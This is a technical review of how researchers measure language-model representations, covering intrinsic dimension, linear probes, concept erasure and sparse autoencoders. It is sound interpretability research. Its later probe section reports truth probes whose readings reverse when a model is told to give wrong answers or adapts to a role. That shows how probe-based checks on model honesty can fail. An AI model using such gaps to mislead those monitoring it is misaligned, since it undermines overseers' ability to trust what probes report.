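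In Pedashenko and colleagues' data, dimension correlated with loss, but the correlation became weak when they divided the loss by the length of the text. Length can't explain the correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found earlier, because they cut every text to 1,024 tokens and averaged the loss over tokens. Pedashenko and colleagues also used smaller models, included texts as short as 150 tokens and took activations from the last layer, while the earlier correlation was strongest nearer the middle layers. Their estimator was different too. It was based on *persistent homology*, which in one version measures the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. The higher the dimension, the faster this length grows as points are added. Doubling the number of points hardly changes it on a curve, but increases it by about 41% on a flat sheet and about 87% in ten dimensions.

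The choice of texts may matter most. Pedashenko and colleagues removed any text whose estimate was unstable or fell outside the range 2 to 18, and the dependence that remained was among texts with very low ID. Very repetitive text has a low ID and is easy to predict, so a collection with a lot of it would show a link between dimension and loss that ordinary prose might not. The Pile contains computer code and other repetitive material. Running both estimators on the same texts and layers would test this explanation.

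### Why fiction has a higher estimate than science

Pedashenko and colleagues also compared genres, using one cloud per text. They report average dimensions of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic text and 10.5 for creative or opinion writing, though the averages for sources in the last group ranged from 9 to 10.5. Medical papers had the lowest estimates and short stories the highest. The order of the sources was almost the same for all three models.

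One group of researchers concludes that scientific text is "representationally simple" for current models, while fiction needs additional degrees of freedom. Vocabulary could explain the difference more simply. Texts with more varied words had higher dimension estimates (correlations of about 0.45 to 0.5 in one model), and texts that repeated words from one sentence to the next had lower ones (about −0.4). Scientific papers, unlike stories, repeat their technical terms. Grammatical variety made little difference.

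Difficulty also had a large effect within a single set of texts. Pedashenko and colleagues measured 189 texts that each exist in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. The average dimension estimate was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones. The researchers describe genre as the stronger factor, but this difference of 3 is at least as large as the one between scientific prose and fiction.

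Text can have a high estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) without having rich content. Scrambling the inner letters of every word, in the same way each time the word appeared, raised the median estimate for Google's Gemma model from 8.7 to 11.2, which is higher than the average for fiction. Estimates were also extremely high for machine-written text that had broken down into unconnected fragments, and extremely low for text stuck in a loop. A prompt that raises the ID of a model's output could therefore have made the writing either more varied or less coherent.

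### Multiple-choice questions

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for a connection between dimension and when a model settles on an answer. They gave 28 open models multiple-choice questions on topics such as science, grammar, film reviews and cause and effect, and recorded the activation of the last token, where the model has to produce a letter such as A or B. The dimension estimates were between 5 and 37, in models with widths from 768 to 4,096.

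How intrinsic dimension (ID) changed across layers depended on where it was measured. In the output of each layer's MLP, before the model adds it to the residual stream, ID typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. In the residual stream, ID changed more smoothly and more often in one direction. That makes sense, since the stream accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers. A claim such as "dimension peaks at layer 15" is therefore ambiguous without the measurement location.

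Joshi and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see when the answer emerged. They applied the model's final scoring matrix to the residual stream at each layer and checked whether the correct letter scored highest. Accuracy often jumped around the peak in ID or just after it. They suggest that models compress their representations shortly before committing to an answer, but say that the evidence is only correlational. Their account of science questions is hard to interpret because they describe accuracy as rising steadily through the layers and also as rising most sharply after the peak.

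ID was a poor predictor of model accuracy. Llama models with a lower final-layer ID tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot between datasets. The relationship disappeared when Joshi and colleagues compared only models that beat the baseline accuracy, which suggests that it came mostly from the difference between models that could do the task and those that could not.

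Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the final-layer ID. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, accuracy usually rose too, although some smaller models got worse beyond a certain number. Joshi and colleagues see the lower ID as a sign of more efficient compression. But examples also show a model what form the answer should take. If it learns that the next token must be a letter from A to D, its final-layer activations have fewer outcomes to represent, whether or not its answers are correct. For example, a model that answered "A" to every question could also have a very low ID.

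### Do models use only 1–3% of their dimensions?

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) reports that activations occupy only 1–3% of the available space. Mabrok ran Wikipedia passages through six models, pooled about 1,800 token activations at each layer, and estimated their intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. The percentage is the highest estimate at any layer after the embedding, divided by the model's width.

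| Model | Width | Peak ID | Peak ID ÷ width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% |

The estimated dimension peaks at close to 20 in every model, so nearly all the variation in the percentage comes from the model's width. Taken literally, the figures would mean GPT-2 XL uses half as large a share of its space as the much smaller GPT-2. The estimates may also be too low, because nearest-neighbour estimates from so few points often are.

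Even with perfect estimates, dividing ID by width would not give the share of capacity in use. Width is the number of linear directions available, and a surface with a low ID can curve through many of them.

Suppose a model of width 4,096 has one feature for each axis, and exactly one feature is present at a time, with varying strength. Every activation then lies on one axis, and a single number describes its position there. With enough data, TwoNN would give an ID of about 1, which is 0.02% of the width. But if all the features are equally common, the participation ratio is almost 4,096, or about 100% of the width, because the activations together vary along every axis.

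If 20 features varied at a time instead, the ID would be about 20, however many features the model could use. This could be one reason for the constant peak in Mabrok's results, since wider models may store more features without more of them varying at once. ID is a poor measure of how many features a model stores, which is what "capacity" usually suggests.

Pedashenko and colleagues found signs of the same gap in real text. Their local estimates of intrinsic dimension were around 10, but their estimate of the number of linear dimensions was about 60. The second figure is indirect, because it is the number of principal components whose combined share of variance correlated most strongly with intrinsic dimension. It is better treated as evidence that the surface is curved than as an exact count.

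The percentage doesn't measure a share of volume either, because a 20-dimensional surface has no volume in a 768-dimensional space. It also doesn't measure the share of possible states, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If a model could distinguish ten positions along each coordinate, 20 coordinates would allow 10²⁰ combinations and 40 would allow 10⁴⁰.

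Mabrok uses the low percentages to argue for shrinking models, and suggests that some later layers could lose 50–90% of their parameters with little harm. That would be more plausible if the activations lay on a flat 20-dimensional surface, because a narrower layer could represent all of it. Mabrok did measure very low curvature, but only within small neighbourhoods, where any smooth surface looks nearly flat. Mabrok also acknowledges that the activations may form several separate pieces, or may not lie on a single surface.

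### The same content under different instructions

Most of these studies changed the text itself. Researchers can instead test the effect of an instruction by keeping the text fixed and changing only the words around it. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) did this with sentences expressing joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. They presented each sentence with no task, with an instruction to classify it, or after worked examples. They treated the activations for each emotion as a separate cloud and measured how easily a linear classifier could tell the five clouds apart.

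The instruction made the clouds easier to separate at the last token, from about layer 8 onwards. This was largely because each class's cloud had a lower participation ratio, meaning it occupied fewer dimensions, although the clouds' positions relative to each other also changed. Worked examples separated the clouds further, even when there were too few examples to match the accuracy achieved with the instruction alone.

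Accuracy could also change a great deal while separation stayed almost the same. With five worked examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the researchers chose (random guessing among the five labels would score 0.2). Yet the clouds were about equally separable at the final layer in the best and worst runs. In another test, the examples used consistently wrong labels, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences. Accuracy was low, but the clouds were as separable as with the right labels.

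Kirsanov and colleagues attribute these failures to poor alignment with the model's readout, the final matrix that turns activations into words. The activations for joyful sentences can form a tight group, well away from the others, but in a place where the matrix doesn't produce "Joy". The results show that a model can arrange the content well for a task and still give the wrong answer. Separability is only one summary of the geometry, however, so the number of occupied dimensions could still have differed between runs.

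Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked what kind of transformation maps a model's activations under one prompt to its activations under another. They used three language models and three models that also accept images. For example, they gave Llama 3 the same 1,920 stories, once with a question about the topic and once with a question about the emotion. For each pair of prompts, they looked for one rule that would turn every activation under the first prompt into the activation for the same item under the second. They tried five types of rule, each more flexible than the one before, and tested them on items held out from fitting.

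| Type of rule | Formula | Effect on dimension counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | x + b | None |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | None |
| Rotation and separate scaling of each coordinate | b + (x − a)QD | Can raise or lower them |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Can raise or lower them |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Can raise or lower them |

Here a and b are fixed vectors, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D stretches or shrinks each coordinate by its own factor, M is any matrix and g is a small neural network. Translation moves the whole cloud of points, rotation turns it, and uniform scaling enlarges or shrinks it, all without changing its shape. These transformations leave the participation ratio, TwoNN and GRIDE estimates unchanged, as in the earlier test with rotated coordinates.

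Rotating or shifting a cloud of activations can change what a model does without changing the participation ratio. Suppose each story's activation is (t, e, 0), where t represents its topic and e its emotion. If t and e vary independently with equal variance, the participation ratio is 2. Suppose also that later layers name whatever is in the first coordinate, and answer in French if the third coordinate is above 1. Rotating the cloud by a quarter turn gives (e, −t, 0), so the model names the emotion instead of the topic. Adding 3 to the third coordinate makes every answer French. The participation ratio is still 2 after either change.

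An affine rule can also mix coordinates and stretch the cloud along any direction. For example, a question about emotion might double e and halve t, so that stories group mainly by emotion. The variances of e and t would go from 1 and 1 to 4 and 1/4, and the participation ratio would drop from 2 to 1.1. A question about topic could do the reverse and also give 1.1. The two prompts would then have the same participation ratio even though their answers differ. A probe could still read both properties under either prompt.

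Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that translation, rotation and uniform scaling explained much of the change in activations between prompts. However, an affine rule was the first to come close to reproducing how the second prompt grouped the items by the property it asked about. Scaling each coordinate separately was not enough, which isn't surprising if single coordinates have no special meaning.

The researchers also tested the rules by intervening on the model. While it processed an item under the first prompt, they replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation that a rule predicted for the second prompt, then let the model continue. Among the simpler types of rule, affine rules came closest to recovering the second prompt's answers, but translation also moved the answers in that direction, as did rotation with uniform scaling. Those last two types cannot have changed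 the number of occupied dimensions at the layer where the researchers intervened, so redirecting the answers did not require a change in dimension there, although later layers may have changed it.

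## What probes can and cannot say about the information present

Two prompts can produce activations that occupy the same number of dimensions but carry different information. Researchers use probes to test the activations for specific properties chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can show that a property is decodable from the activations, but not whether the model uses it or how much other information is present.

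### How a linear probe works

To build a probe that detects French, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand texts, records one activation from each at the same layer and token position, and labels it "French" or "not French". The probe multiplies each number h₁, h₂, … in the activation by a weight and adds a constant:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe then converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the language model stays fixed. The weights define a direction in activation space, and b sets the threshold along it. A property with several values, such as part of speech, needs one set of weights for each value. For a quantity, such as a date, the researcher fits the score directly to the number.

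The researcher then tests the probe on new texts and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe labelled names in text with 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86%.

### Why probes do not add up to a total

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess only if the average activation differs between the labels. In the earlier four-dimensional example, where activations have the form (±1, ±1, 3, 0), linear probes can answer six yes/no questions perfectly. Two are about the sign of one coordinate, and four are about whether the activation has a particular combination of signs. A seventh question is whether the two signs match. The activation determines the answer,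 but the average activation is (0, 0, 3, 0) for both answers, so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than a constant guess.

Two occupied directions therefore give six successful probes and one failure. These counts depend on which questions the researcher asks, and no list of questions is complete. Different properties can also share directions. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) studied BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They found the directions that carried people's professions in short biographies, and could partly decode gender from the same directions. Adding up the directions for each property would therefore count some of them twice.

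### Counting the directions for one property

A more modest aim is to count the directions that carry a single property. In *iterative nullspace projection*, a researcher trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation, and repeats with a new probe until none does better than always guessing the most common label. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) applied 35 rounds to word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. After the projection, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy.

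Repeatedly fitting a linear probe and removing its direction can remove more directions than necessary. Suppose a property z is either +1 or −1, and two coordinates of the activation are (z + n, n), where n is large random noise unrelated to z. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives z exactly. Removing this probe's direction leaves a component proportional to z + 2n. That component is still slightly informative about z, so the procedure removes it too and counts two directions. Removing the first coordinate alone would have been enough, because only the noise n would remain.

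Belrose and colleagues' method, LEACE, removes a property from the activations with the smallest possible change. On 18 word classes in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and still left the classes slightly decodable. The smaller number doesn't measure the model either, because the averages of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions and the researchers chose 18 classes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a property with two values, LEACE never needs more than one direction.

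Iterative counts also depend on the number of labels, because each round can remove as many directions as there are labels. In BERT, which has a width of 768, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions for grammatical relations, which had 41 labels, and 22 for the ends of phrases, which had two. Those counts correspond to 18 rounds and 11 rounds. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label, while Ravfogel and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds.

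The number of directions found also depends partly on chance. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated one of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and got 900 directions where the original had 675. They attribute such differences largely to random starting weights. The figure of 900 is 20 rounds multiplied by 45 labels. These directions can't all be independent, because the space has only 768 dimensions, and the measured rank of the activations fell by only 440.

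The sample of data can change the result even with LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues looked for the directions that carry a speaker's identity in HuBERT, a speech model. Directions estimated from 40 speakers worked poorly for new speakers. With 1,172 speakers the results improved, and they kept improving as the researchers enlarged the subspace to 700 dimensions. The set of directions may also not be unique. For gender in BERT, logistic regression and LEACE found different directions, each of which predicted gender as well as the whole activation did.

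### The gap between decodable and used

A powerful probe may succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training a probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

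On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones used as a control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity.

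Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is unlike natural language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will help when patched into another run. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

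Passing such a control makes it more likely that the information is in the activations, but a model can carry information it doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues tested for use with *amnesic probing*, which removes information about a property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting words. They compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it to 89.7%. Accuracy was high at first because BERT could see the word it had to predict. Probes could also find the starts and ends of phrases with 83–85% accuracy, well above the 59% from always guessing the most common label, but removing that information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, removing the phrase information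 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so whether a model appears to use a property depends somewhat on the task.

Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six is too few to rule out a relationship, and some of the damage came from removing hundreds of directions at once. The results for 45 fine-grained parts of speech show how serious that problem is:

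| Experiment | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, iterative projection | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 2025 rerun, iterative projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| 2025 rerun, LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the iterative method gave no evidence that BERT used this property. LEACE did, because random removal of the same size had almost no effect. The original conclusion was probably right for this property, but it greatly exaggerated the size of the effect.

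Recent tests find the same gap in newer models between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined sentences like "Ann promised Bob to leave", where the reader must work out who is leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe was right every time, but the model answered correctly only 79.2% of the time. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often decode a thing's category in Qwen3 14B, but changing activations along the directions they found had little effect on the words the model predicted. The effect was stronger in two Llama models.

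Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into components called latents. They ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%.

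Part of that gap comes from the ranking method, which doesn't account for how active each latent is on these questions. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by their contribution to the probe's score, removing 16 of them changed 17.6% of the answers. So the probe's direction overlapped with what the model used, but its largest weights were a poor guide to which latents mattered.

A probe can also fail to decode information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the predicted count even though a linear probe could barely decode the count from them.

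### Reading a probe under a different prompt

A probe's score may change under a new prompt because the information has changed, because all the activations have shifted together, or because the information now lies along another direction. Suppose that under the original prompt, activations are at (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The probe classifies a statement as true if the first coordinate is above zero. The table shows what could happen under a second prompt.

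| Change | True statements | False statements | Old probe's scores | New probe trained under the second prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 and 2 | Same direction, with the threshold at 3 |
| Moved direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | Reads the second coordinate |
| Lost content | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | Fails |

In the first case, the old probe classifies every statement as true, although the model still separates true statements from false ones perfectly. This is a realistic risk, since Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that translation and rotation explain much of how activations change between prompts.

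To detect an offset, a researcher needs probe scores for labeled true and false statements under the second prompt. Subtracting the average score of the false statements from the average score of the true ones cancels any shift common to both. If the difference is smaller than under the first prompt, training a new probe under the second prompt shows whether the information is still linearly decodable. The new probe should be trained on as much data as the old one and tested on statements not used in its training.

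The difference can also reverse, which is harder to interpret because either the direction now has the opposite meaning or the model represents those particular statements differently. Questions that the second prompt should not affect can help distinguish these explanations, since their scores should also reverse if the direction has flipped for everything.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers, then replayed conversations to the model. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, which removes any offset the two scores share. In one test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. The difference changed sign, even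 for basic science questions. The probe may therefore have detected which answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one.

Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe more robust. Its readings still reversed during a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness and another in which it appeared to endorse chakras, but only for questions on the conversation's topic. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, so neither an offset nor a reversal of the whole direction can explain the result. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

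The most likely explanation is that the model represented the claims on that topic differently, although the direction could have moved for that topic alone. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was adapting to a role. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect.

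### Properties that lie on curves

A linear probe measures an activation's position along one straight direction, so it describes a property arranged in a circle poorly. Suppose a model places the days of the year evenly around a circle, so that December is next to January. A straight-line fit to the day number can explain at most 61% of its variance, even though a point's position on the circle determines the date exactly. Two probes, one for each axis of the circle, would recover the date. Yes/no probes can also fail. If summer and winter are opposite quarters of the circle, their combined average is the same as that of spring and autumn, so a linear probe trained to detect "summer or winter" gives the same output for every day.

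*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test for such shapes. The researcher proposes a shape, such as a circle, a line or a set of clusters, and calculates how far apart the dates would be on it. The method then fits a three-dimensional linear projection of the activations to reproduce those distances, and scores the fit on new examples. In a related task about how long events last, randomly reassigned labels fitted much worse than real ones, so the method doesn't just find whatever shape the researcher proposes.

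The shape that best fitted the last token's activations depended on the question. Each prompt gave the dates of three people's birthdays or other events and ended in a phrase for the model to complete. A circle fitted best in nearly all the models tested when the answer was the person who did something first, while clusters fitted best when the answer was the person born in a particular season. This structure probably affects the model's answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to just two dimensions that the method identified reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

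The names of the shapes are less certain because several shapes often had similar scores. The exact date may also still be decodable from other directions, even when the activations form clusters in a three-dimensional view. The change applies only to tokens after the question, because these models process tokens from left to right and the activations at the date are the same whatever question follows. A probe at the last token could therefore find a large difference between the two prompts that a probe at the date would not.

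## How sparse autoencoders list the features active in a context

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions from a model's activations, so researchers don't have to choose which properties to look for, as they do with a probe. They can see which directions a change of prompt switches on or off by comparing the ones the SAE uses for each prompt's activations. The number of active directions is less informative, because it mostly depends on how researchers trained the SAE.

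### From an activation to a list of latents

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list a, with one number for each entry in the dictionary, or *latent*. The decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation x̂:

a = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Each row of the matrix E computes a score for one latent, and each column of D is that latent's direction. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero. In early SAEs, σ was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active if its entry in a is above zero, and that entry is its strength.

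Training adjusts E, D, b and c over millions of activations to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses.

Suppose a model has width two and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be reconstructed exactly as either 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The penalty favours using the third latent alone because the total strength is then 5 rather than 7. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how far the activation extends in that direction. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third latent has a strength of 4.5 rather than 5.

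Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. A *top-k* SAE keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any score below it. A *BatchTopK* SAE keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, with an average of k per token, and switches to a single fixed threshold after training.

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually reported as an average over many tokens. A latent's *activation density* is the share of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all the latents add up to the average L0, so in an SAE with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 64, the average density is about 0.4%. A token's *signature* is the set of latents active on it, regardless of how strongly each is active. The signature of the token "Canada" might include latents for countries, North America,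 nouns and words that start with C.

### Comparing signatures

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two signatures with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both divided by the number in at least one. They can also compare the number of active latents or their total strength. The table shows a dictionary of six latents on one token under three prompts.

| Prompt | Strengths of latents 1–6 | Active latents | Total strength | Overlap with A |
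| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 10 | – |
| B | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 5, 3, 2 | 3 | 10 | 0/6 = 0 |

Prompt B activates more latents than prompt A but with half the total strength, so whether it counts as more active depends on the measure. Prompts A and C have the same count and total strength but share no latents.

The Jaccard index gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strong one. It also depends on the sizes of the signatures, so if a signature of 50 latents lies entirely inside one of 100, the index is only 0.5. Even when two signatures are equal in size, an index of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their latents, not half. Total strength is meaningful only if all the directions have the same length, because doubling a direction's length and halving its strength gives the same reconstruction.

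An overlap also needs a baseline, since some latents are active on a large share of all text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the signatures of final tokens while changing one property at a time, such as the script (the same Serbian text in Cyrillic and Latin letters) or the wording (an English text and its paraphrase). Similarly, the overlap between "Answer formally" and "Answer casually" shows an effect of the instruction only if it is lower than the overlap between two phrasings of "Answer formally".

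In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), changing the context or wrapper around a prompt altered the set of active latents more than either of two small local edits did. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that signature overlap closely follows the similarity of the original activations, measured by the angle between them. Researchers who only want to know how much the activations change between prompts may therefore not need an SAE, but an SAE also shows which latents changed.

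### Whoever trains the SAE sets the count

A top-k SAE with k = 64 normally gives 64 active latents on every token, whether the token is a comma or part of the key step in a proof. Comparing two prompts can therefore show that 20 of the latents changed, but not whether the new prompt requires more or fewer of them. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) trained top-k SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with k set to 20, 40 and 80. The average number of active latents per token (L0) was exactly k in each case, and the reconstructions explained 82.8%, 85.7% and 88.2% of the variance, respectively.

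In other designs, the researcher also chooses the average number of active features (L0). *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer with average L0s ranging from 19 to 626. These SAEs all describe the same model, so none of the averages can be read as the number of features the model uses.

Some L0 values may still be better than others. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, while SAEs with an L0 of 5 or 18 learned latents that mixed several features together. Reconstruction error was a poor guide to the right L0. At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary of the correct directions (4.88).

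The true features of real models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the latents' directions began to overlap much more when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value were also the best at predicting labelled properties from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which may be too low. But 200 is a rough guide rather than a count of the model's features, because in one Gemma layer a wide range of higher values gave similar overlap.

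The number of active latents in a JumpReLU SAE can differ between tokens, and so between prompts, because training fixes only the average. If the same SAE gives 60 latents per token under one prompt and 80 under another, the difference comes from the activations, but its meaning is less clear. Stępień and colleagues argue that such variation is largely incidental, since extra latents may be redundant or reflect noise.

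SoftSAE includes a small network that predicts how many latents to use for each input, and a penalty keeps the average near a chosen budget. On an image model, it assigned few latents to pictures of a single object on a plain background and many to pictures containing text. An earlier method, described in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), tends to give fewer latents to tokens that are easier to reconstruct. It gave the start-of-text marker only about 10, which was probably still more than necessary. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets the number from a separate score for the text's complexity, so the higher number for complex texts is not independent evidence that the model represents more features when processing them.

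With an ordinary top-k SAE, reconstruction error may be the best substitute for a count of active latents. If 64 latents reconstruct the activations less accurately under one prompt than under another, the first prompt may require more latents, or its activations may be unlike those the SAE was trained on.

### Longer texts activate more latents

A signature describes one token, but researchers often want to know what is active over a whole prompt or answer. The simplest method is to take the union of the signatures, which includes every latent active on at least one token. If an SAE had 16,384 latents and a random 64 were active on each token, the union would contain about 630 latents after 10 tokens, 5,300 after 100 and 16,000 after 1,000. In real text the union grows more slowly because topics and words repeat, but it never shrinks. A long answer can therefore seem to use much more of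 the dictionary than a short one, even if the two are equally complex at every token.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had to correct for the number of tokens in each sample, even though there were very few. They counted a latent as active in a sample if it was active on any "you" in the user's message, or on any "I" in the reply. Samples with one of these words contained it about twice on average. With two occurrences, a latent with a 40% chance of being active at each one would have a 64% chance of being active at least once (1 − 0.6²). They therefore required latents to be active in 60% of samples at these words, compared with 40% at positions that occur only once.

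Cutting both texts to the same number of tokens makes it easier to compare the sets of latents active anywhere in each text. Another option is to record the share of tokens on which each latent is active, since this doesn't automatically increase with length.

### The Assistant and its personas

Danilov and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot that plays a character still activates the latents it uses in its default role, which they call the Assistant. They studied Gemma 3 4B with JumpReLU SAEs of about 65,000 latents at layers 9, 17 and 22. The model replied to 7,500 emotional messages as the Assistant and to 30,000 in the role of a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In a third setting, it wrote 5,000 stories about other characters.

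At the chosen token positions, 11,755 latents were active in layer 9, 31,357 in layer 17 and 26,364 in layer 22. The researchers kept those that were active in enough samples, differed between settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering. For most token positions, a latent also had to stay active when the researchers reworded the instruction. This left 108, 225 and 196 latents, less than 1% at each layer. These counts depend on the filters as much as a top-k count depends on k, so the overlaps between settings are more informative.

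A latent counted as present in a setting if its average strength there was at least half its highest average in any setting. The counts below show how many latents the settings shared, excluding those most active on "you", a word the story requests didn't use to address anyone.

| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant and roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
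| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that the roleplay personas keep a core of Assistant latents that story characters lack. For example, a latent that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four personas. The main results also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

The table probably overstates the contrast with stories. The filters removed latents that were about equally active in every setting, so the table leaves out much of what all three have in common. The Assistant and roleplay settings also used many of the same user messages, while the story requests were different. Some of the extra overlap between the Assistant and roleplay settings may therefore come from similar text rather than from who is speaking.

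The comparison between the Assistant and the four personas is fairer, because two thirds of their messages differed only in the instruction that assigned the role. All five shared 24 latents at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. Each had 53–58% of the selected latents at layer 9, but only 26–35% at layer 22. The personas seem to become more distinct in later layers, but we can't tell from these percentages whether any of them activates more of the model's space overall.

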